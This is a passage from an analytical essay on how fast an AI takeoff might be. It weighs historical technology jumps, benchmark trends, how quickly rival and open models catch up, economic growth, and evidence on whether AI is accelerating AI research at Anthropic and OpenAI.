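Even the atomic bomb brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Grace found far more jumps in individual product features, such as ship size, than in other measures. Counting all jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, including those that weren't robust, the 16 product features averaged 4.6 each and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The three measures closest to overall value had none. An AI benchmark probably resembles a product feature, so a jump in scores need not mean a jump in AI's value. The study's two AI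 trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of this size, though AlphaGo Zero might have qualified if the study had included Go.

### Why ten events do not give a simple rate

The same ten events support several very different rates.

| Way of counting large, robust jumps | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
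| Share of total progress | 14% |

A forecaster might use the yearly rate to start with about a 1% chance that a particular AI trend will jump in the next ten years. The starting estimate might be 14% for the chance that a particular stretch of progress, such as from human-level AI to far beyond it, will come in a jump.

All these figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats them as an upper bound, but a loose one, partly because the records for some trends cover only short periods and the researchers may have missed jumps.

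The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking what he considered a random enough sample of 50 technologies. In a list posted under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, he marked 12 (24%) as having at least a possible big jump. These were quick judgements, and readers disputed several. One of the 12 is the transistor, but data on computations per dollar show almost no change in the rate of progress when engineers invented the type now used in chips.

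The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. His estimate for AI was well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his reasoning was wrong, partly because he saw nothing in AI like the new physics behind the atomic bomb. Another reader pointed out that a jump at some point in AI's history is much more likely than one just as AI becomes generally capable.

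Jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees AI jump ahead of a trend shouldn't expect progress to return to the old pace.

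### Does AI belong to any class?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson wanted people to reason about AI with abstractions that had already worked elsewhere, such as economists' accounts of how innovations spread. He distrusts arguments about the future that haven't been tested this way. He expects people to insist that their own case is exceptional, as they did during the dot-com boom. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes him recommending "a wary open mind" towards such claims.

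Yudkowsky wrote in the 2005 discussion *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that reference classes work for routine events, when one can look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". He thinks AI has no such class, so people choose whichever comparison supports their view, and he calls the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". For example, Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, while a LessWrong user compared belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true.

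His objection is fair, but it applies equally to his own comparison with human evolution. A forecaster who used no reference classes would have only her model of how AI works to rely on, and Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power shows that this is risky.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo wants people to drop the terms “outside view” and “inside view” and name the method they are using. His list of what he has heard people call an outside view includes extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. Cotra's model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of what people call an inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of “outside view” involve a reference class, and he worries that intuition gains undeserved credit from the good record of reference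 classes.

One reviewer replied that the distinction had often helped them, and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Another still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, but agreed that the term "outside view" made Hanson's comparison with farming and industry sound stronger than it is. Either remedy would help in discussions of takeoff. Someone who says "on the outside view, a fast takeoff is unlikely" might be relying on 38 technological trends, two economic transitions or a feeling that a fast takeoff sounds like science fiction, and these deserve very different weights.

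### Combining several classes

A forecaster can use reference classes without pretending that one of them is correct:

1. Ask one question with a clear threshold, such as whether AI will go from human level to far beyond it within a year.
2. Choose several classes before working out their answers, and leave out any that don't bear on the question. Past promises about AI concern dates, so they drop out here.
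3. Write down each class's answer and how much weight it deserves.
4. Adjust for known differences between AI and the classes, without counting anything that a class already includes.

The weights below are only illustrative. They are highest for technologies in general, which have the most cases, and lowest for human evolution.

| Reference class | Chance of a fast takeoff | Weight | Contribution |
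|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in general | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Economic growth modes | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
| Human evolution | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| Total | | 100% | 26% |

Suppose the forecaster thinks competition between rich companies makes sudden jumps less likely in AI than in most technologies, so she multiplies the odds by 0.7. She then doubles them because companies can copy software instantly and use AI to improve AI. Together these adjustments multiply the odds by 1.4, which raises her probability from 26% to 33%.

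If she had given human evolution 50% of the weight and technologies in general 20%, she would have started at 41% and finished at 49%. In this example, the choice of weights matters more than both adjustments together.

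## Evidence on how smooth and how widely shared AI progress is

In the last example, the forecaster used reference classes to arrive at a 33% chance of a fast takeoff and a 67% chance of a slow one. We can learn more from current AI progress if we split fast takeoff into two hypotheses. In a sudden local jump, one system goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months, while its rivals stay far behind. A fast but continuous takeoff also takes less than about a year, but it passes through many intermediate systems, and several companies stay near the front. Slow takeoff is the third hypothesis.

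The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Observation | Sudden local jump | Fast but continuous | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats most forecasts of its test scores | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| No model is years ahead of the earlier trend | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Progress speeds up after 2024 | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| Rivals match the leader within months | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| World economic growth is still ordinary in 2026 | 95% | 90% | 80% |

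Suppose the forecaster divides her 33% into 11% for a sudden local jump and 22% for a fast but continuous takeoff. Multiplying each starting probability by the figures in its column gives 0.0079, 0.0379 and 0.0633. Dividing each by their sum gives 7%, 35% and 58%. Her total probability of a fast takeoff therefore rises from 33% to 42%, although the probability of a sudden local jump falls from 11% to 7%. But the first and third observations are largely the same development, and if she leaves out the first, the total rises only to 38%.

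### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Companies' best models tend to reach the top of any one test within one to three years, so a single test can't show a long trend. Epoch AI therefore combines results from 59 tests and 264 models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's general ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

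In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, and all of them are within about 2.2 points of a straight line, which is less than two months of progress. The line fitted to models released up to June 2026 gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 167.

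The change to reasoning models brought a small jump. In September 2024 the new trend line started about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. In its search for historical jumps, AI Impacts ignored any that amounted to less than ten years of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI could have missed one because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. However,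 the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The date and cause of the acceleration are also uncertain. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, months before the first reasoning models came out. But the analysis used some pre-2023 data, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so progress on the index may still be accelerating.

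Abilities can grow quickly even when the index rises in a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months.

### Why faster progress mostly changes the date

Suppose human level is 20 points above today's best model, and "far beyond" is another 40 points up. (Nobody knows the real distances, but 40 points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.)

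| Pace, points per year | Years until human level | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 6.7 years |
| 14 | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 year |

The acceleration since 2024 would bring human-level AI about two years closer and more than halve the length of the takeoff, but the takeoff would still be slow. For it to last only a year, progress would have to be almost three times as fast as it has been since 2024. That could happen if AI starts doing most AI research, but people still directed the research behind the gains so far. An early arrival of human-level AI is therefore much better evidence about timelines than about what happens afterwards.

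### Time horizons

METR's time horizons also show fast growth without an obvious break. The longest task that AI could complete half the time rose from about 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings, according to Globaia, an educational site summarising METR's results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series. The 89-day estimate is probably a little too short, because METR later corrected its method and cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

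The horizons are also one of the 59 inputs to the index, so the two are not independent confirmations of smooth progress.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. If one company's next model had a true horizon of 40 hours and another's had 400, the tests might not distinguish them. So the horizons are good evidence of smooth progress up to early 2026 but would be poor at detecting a jump now. They also don't directly show how far behind open models are, because none of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a METR result.

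### How tests can create a jump

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, seems to show a much more sudden change. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These figures come from comparable set-ups.

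OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, but from a different set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. MindStudio, a software company, criticises OpenAI's chart for placing this figure beside the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Changing the set-up added 37 points to the same model's score on the same day, more than the gain from July to September.

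Even a jump in comparable scores doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped. If a task has ten steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. The table shows what happens when each new model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before.

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
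|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The improvement from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on the hundred-step task from almost zero to more than a third. The next improvement is just as large by the same measure but hardly changes the ten-step score.

The jump in usefulness can still be real, as it was for the first non-stop transatlantic flight. A model that completes all hundred steps once in 38,000 attempts is of little use to a customer who needs every step done.

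The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also looks steadier when the scores are converted into odds. If the three scores are treated as success rates, they correspond to odds of about 1:200, 1:2.3 and 1.7:1, so the odds roughly tripled each month both before and after July. Three scores are too few to establish a trend. An Anthropic model's result came between the low scores of March and OpenAI's result, so the gains didn't come from one company alone. Because the test was new in March, it is unknown how many years of earlier progress the rise represents.

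Mathematics shows the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored under 10%, though possibly on an earlier version of the test. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 is only about 12.5 points above Opus 4.5. If an S-shaped curve runs through scores of 10% and 88%, the 12.5 index points before Opus 4.5 would have raised the score from 0.2% to 10%, and the 12.5 after Fable 5 can add at most 12 percentage points.

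### How often the lead changes

A local takeoff requires one project to get ahead and stay ahead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no model has led for nearly that long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

However, only five of the 12 changes of top model on Epoch AI's list from September 2024 to June 2026 put a different company in first place. OpenAI held first place for about 85 of those 91 weeks, because it often replaced its own best model.

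The time rivals needed to catch up is more useful for judging how concentrated progress is. OpenAI set ten records in that period that another company later matched. Rivals took between six weeks and seven months to release a model with at least the same index score, with a median of about three and a half months. These figures are rough because the uncertainty in a model's score is often larger than its lead. Still, they are much more consistent with several companies improving at a similar pace than with one company being years ahead.

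Small leads can also depend on how the ranking works. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, another company that ranks models, changed its index twice in a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 began five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, was two ahead after the first change and tied after the second, though neither model had changed.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and said it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. Fable's score in OpenAI's own comparison left out nine of the 122 tasks, but the leading companies are still close.

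### How far open models trail

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its abilities are available far beyond the company that built it. Each of the four models below was, at the time of its release, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's list.

| Open model | Released | Index | First closed model at least as good | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
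| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

These lags slightly understate how far behind open models usually are, because the gap grows again until the next open release. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it was almost ten points ahead of Kimi K3, or about eight months at the current pace. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for tests, which would make the true gap larger. Even a lag of a year would be short compared with the permanent lead in Yudkowsky's original scenario.

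### Computing power and hidden models

Progress at the frontier now depends on enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These costs make a sudden jump by a small, poorly funded team less likely, but they limit how many companies can stay near the front. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

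Chinese companies built all four of the open models above and have stayed within months of the frontier despite this kind of disadvantage. That suggests better algorithms and copying can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Measuring how much is hard because companies keep their training compute secret. Costa found no public compute estimates for the closed 2026 models in his sample, and only seven of his 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

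Public rankings may also understate the leaders' advantage, because a company can use a model internally before it sells access. According to Globaia, METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave a higher figure for recent progress than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers.

How much this matters depends on who holds models back. If every leading company waits four months before a release, their relative positions stay the same, but open models that appear four months behind are really eight months behind. If only the leader waits, its lead over its rivals is also four months longer than it appears. Evidence that the leader holds models back longer than its rivals would raise the probability of a local takeoff much more than evidence that all leading companies hold models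 back.

A lead of a few months could also matter far more if progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a lead of three and a half months is about 4 points. If the leader's AI improved ten times as fast, the same lead would be about 40 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Even if rivals got the same speed-up three and a half months later, they might still be far behind during the months that matter. Today's short lags are therefore good evidence that no developer has a monopoly on progress now, but weaker evidence that progress would stay shared in a very fast takeoff.

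### Growth of the economy

World output still grows by roughly 3% a year, far below the 19% or so that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

AI companies' revenue is growing far faster. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion, more than four times the total for them and xAI at the end of 2025. That is only about 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

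If the $135 billion in revenue tripled every year and were all new output, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in 2027, 0.7 in 2028, 2 in 2029 and 6 in 2030. Revenue is a crude measure, because some of it replaces other spending and some customers gain much more than they pay. But the example shows that growth can look ordinary a few years before a boom, so ordinary growth in 2026 should count only slightly against a slow takeoff. Growth that is still 3% once AI can do most research should count more heavily.

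Gains on particular tasks may take a long time to reach the whole economy. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive and let programmers finish a task 56% faster. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings from AI, a share no higher than a year earlier. AI models also fall short in ordinary jobs. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index.

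Baily and colleagues compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive, but growth returned to normal once everybody had one. The electric dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to new products and new ways of organising factories. The microscope made research more productive. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, though they expect companies to take a long time to adopt it.

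If AI raised output by 20% over ten years and then stopped improving, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. That would be a huge economic success, but far below Christiano's takeoff threshold. Sustaining 19% growth would require AI to keep improving and to take over much of the work of inventing and building things.

### Results that would favour another hypothesis

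The thresholds below are judgements, but stating them now makes it harder to claim later that any outcome fits.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Would favour a sudden local jump | Would favour a fast but continuous takeoff | Would favour a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | About 14 points a year | One model lands 30 points above the line, with no rival near it | The yearly gain doubles, then doubles again, at several companies | The gain stays near 14 or falls after AI takes over most research |
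| Time for rivals to match the leader | About three and a half months | More than a year and rising | Weeks or a few months, even as progress accelerates | A few months, at a steady pace |
| Open models | Months behind | Several years behind at the current pace | Months behind, with the gap in ability widening | Months behind, with a stable gap in ability |
| Hardware for the best models | Very large data centres | A small, cheap system beats the largest ones | AI improves quickly on hardware that several companies already own | Each advance has to wait for new chips and power |
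| World growth | About 3% a year | Still about 3% when AI is far beyond human level | A sharp rise within a year of human-level AI | About 19% a year for four years before any one-year doubling |

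## Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

A fast takeoff would probably need AI to do most AI research, so that each improvement helps produce the next. Such a loop can keep speeding up, or it can fade out if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### When the loop speeds up by itself

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The outcome then depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software that is twice as efficient needs half the computing power for the same result.

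1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
2. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take the following times.

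| *r* | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 87 months | 321 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |

An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but 38 months is still a slow takeoff. The speed of takeoff also depends on the starting pace. In Davidson's example, the first doubling after AGI takes two weeks, so ten doublings would take 20 weeks at *r* = 1 and about two years at *r* = 0.7. Even at *r* = 0.7, the first five would take only 20 weeks, so a slowing feedback loop could still produce large changes early on.

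### Estimates of the return to research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down.

They also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The last column gives the *r* each estimate implies if research effort still triples every year.

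| Estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, the authors' choice | 3x | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at leading companies run from twofold to threefold a year, and companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI researchers. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of 1.6. Crox's figure for his re-run of Davidson's model was 1.25. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1.

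### Trials with software developers

The return to research matters for the loop only to the extent that AI does useful research. METR tested a small part of this in early 2025, when it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had helped them, and on average they overestimated how much time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

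Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part before, AI reduced task time by 18% this time, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

These results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR considers the new trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

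People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The medians for the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor project. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial running then found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

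### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and research systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic's research automation index, published in September, estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

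OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks alone. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

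The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In late August, the figure was roughly $600, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Researchers also said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, or 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is close to the value that METR's respondents reported and far below the speedups many people claim.

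Outside tests have found agents less useful on open research. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study of four attempts at fully autonomous research, in which the AI showed poor judgement about what to try and made mistakes carrying it out. Both tests used models weaker than those the leading companies now have internally.

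### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research between August and October 2026. METR looked at internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, using scores that include three models Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. That period already includes most of the faster progress since 2024, so METR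 has probably found a second acceleration.

The size of the acceleration depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates from different analyses of the tests range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Epoch AI's public index doesn't show a doubling in the pace of progress in 2026 either, since the best models' scores stayed close to a straight line. Anthropic was behind OpenAI on that index for most of this period, so some of its gain may have come from catching up. Alternatively, the unreleased models may show an acceleration that hasn't yet reached the public rankings.

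METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that none of them accounts for how long it has lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Readers can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own but doesn't list which. According to him, one of METR's conclusions is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to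 training a model on its own.

### Has Anthropic reached twofold acceleration?

The estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must decide whether its models are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

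METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was just below 2 and that it described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

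Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reading is reasonable, though it depends on how strictly one applies the rule. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. For a takeoff forecast, the difference between 1.7 and 2 matters little compared with whether the figure keeps rising.

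### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that is true, the pace of AI research could have only doubled, because staff productivity and the pace of research are different measures.

| What it measures | Latest figure | Who produced it |
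|---|---|---|
| Code written | About 8 times as many lines per engineer as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Tasks completed | 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours | OpenAI |
| Personal productivity | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, in polls and interviews |
| Overall rate of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's test scores |

Research uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research as a whole. It comes between personal productivity and overall progress, and nobody has measured it well. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI then makes the coding eight times as fast.

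| Weeks spent on | Without AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, more to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reviewing code | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Waiting for experiments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8.25 | 10 |

In the middle column the research uplift is only 1.2. In the last column it is 1, because people need the time they saved to check the extra code. Speeding up one step helps only as much as the other steps allow, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

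Faster research speeds up only part of overall progress, since models also improve because companies buy more chips. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, 3.6-fold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, making algorithms improve 1.2 times as fast would make effective compute grow about 10% faster. To double the rate of overall progress without buying chips any faster, algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast as before. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) concludes from similar reasoning that METR's twofold figure understates how much AI is helping researchers. This conclusion is right if METR has identified the cause correctly.

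### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

A loop is self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating even after companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The test *r* > 1 applies when AI does all the research and twice as many copies do twice as much research. While people still do much of the research, doubling efficiency may not double research effort. If it multiplies research effort by 2^*s*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − *s*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* × *s* is above 1.

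Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's index that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. When *r* is 1, the loop is self-sustaining if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

To see how close AI companies were, they used an earlier survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. Effort therefore doubles about every 8 points, and *s* is about 0.56, a little over half the value required for the loop.

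That estimate was meant to be generous, because staff probably overstate their gains and a more productive programmer doesn't raise all research effort in proportion. But the answer depends heavily on *r*. If the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress is right and effort has only tripled, *r* is 2.1 and *r* × *s* is about 1.2, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort has probably been growing faster than that lately. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

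The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the researchers expect the true figure to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their September estimate gives reasonable grounds to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining during 2025 and early 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027.

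METR's later finding doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and that a loop of AI improving AI can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate. It adds that companies that share improvements could form a self-sustaining loop together even if none of them has one alone.

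This difference has a large effect on the length of the takeoff. In the last section's example, human level was 20 points away and "far beyond" another 40. Suppose the whole frontier now moves at 28 points a year, twice its pace since 2024. If the pace stays at 28, the takeoff lasts about 17 months. If it doubles again after a year, the takeoff lasts about 10 months and counts as fast. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration continuing to compound in this way.

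### Experiments, chips and easy improvements

The strongest reason to expect the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to stall is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, researchers couldn't test them all on the same chips.

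How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, and AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same.

| Can labour replace experiments? | Research effort with 10x labour | With 100x labour |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1x | 1x |
| Partly | 2.2x | 4.6x |
| Fully | 4x | 34x |

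In the middle case, doubling the labour raises effort by only a third of a doubling, so *r* would have to be above 3 for the loop to sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate from past spending which case is most accurate, but their results were inconclusive.

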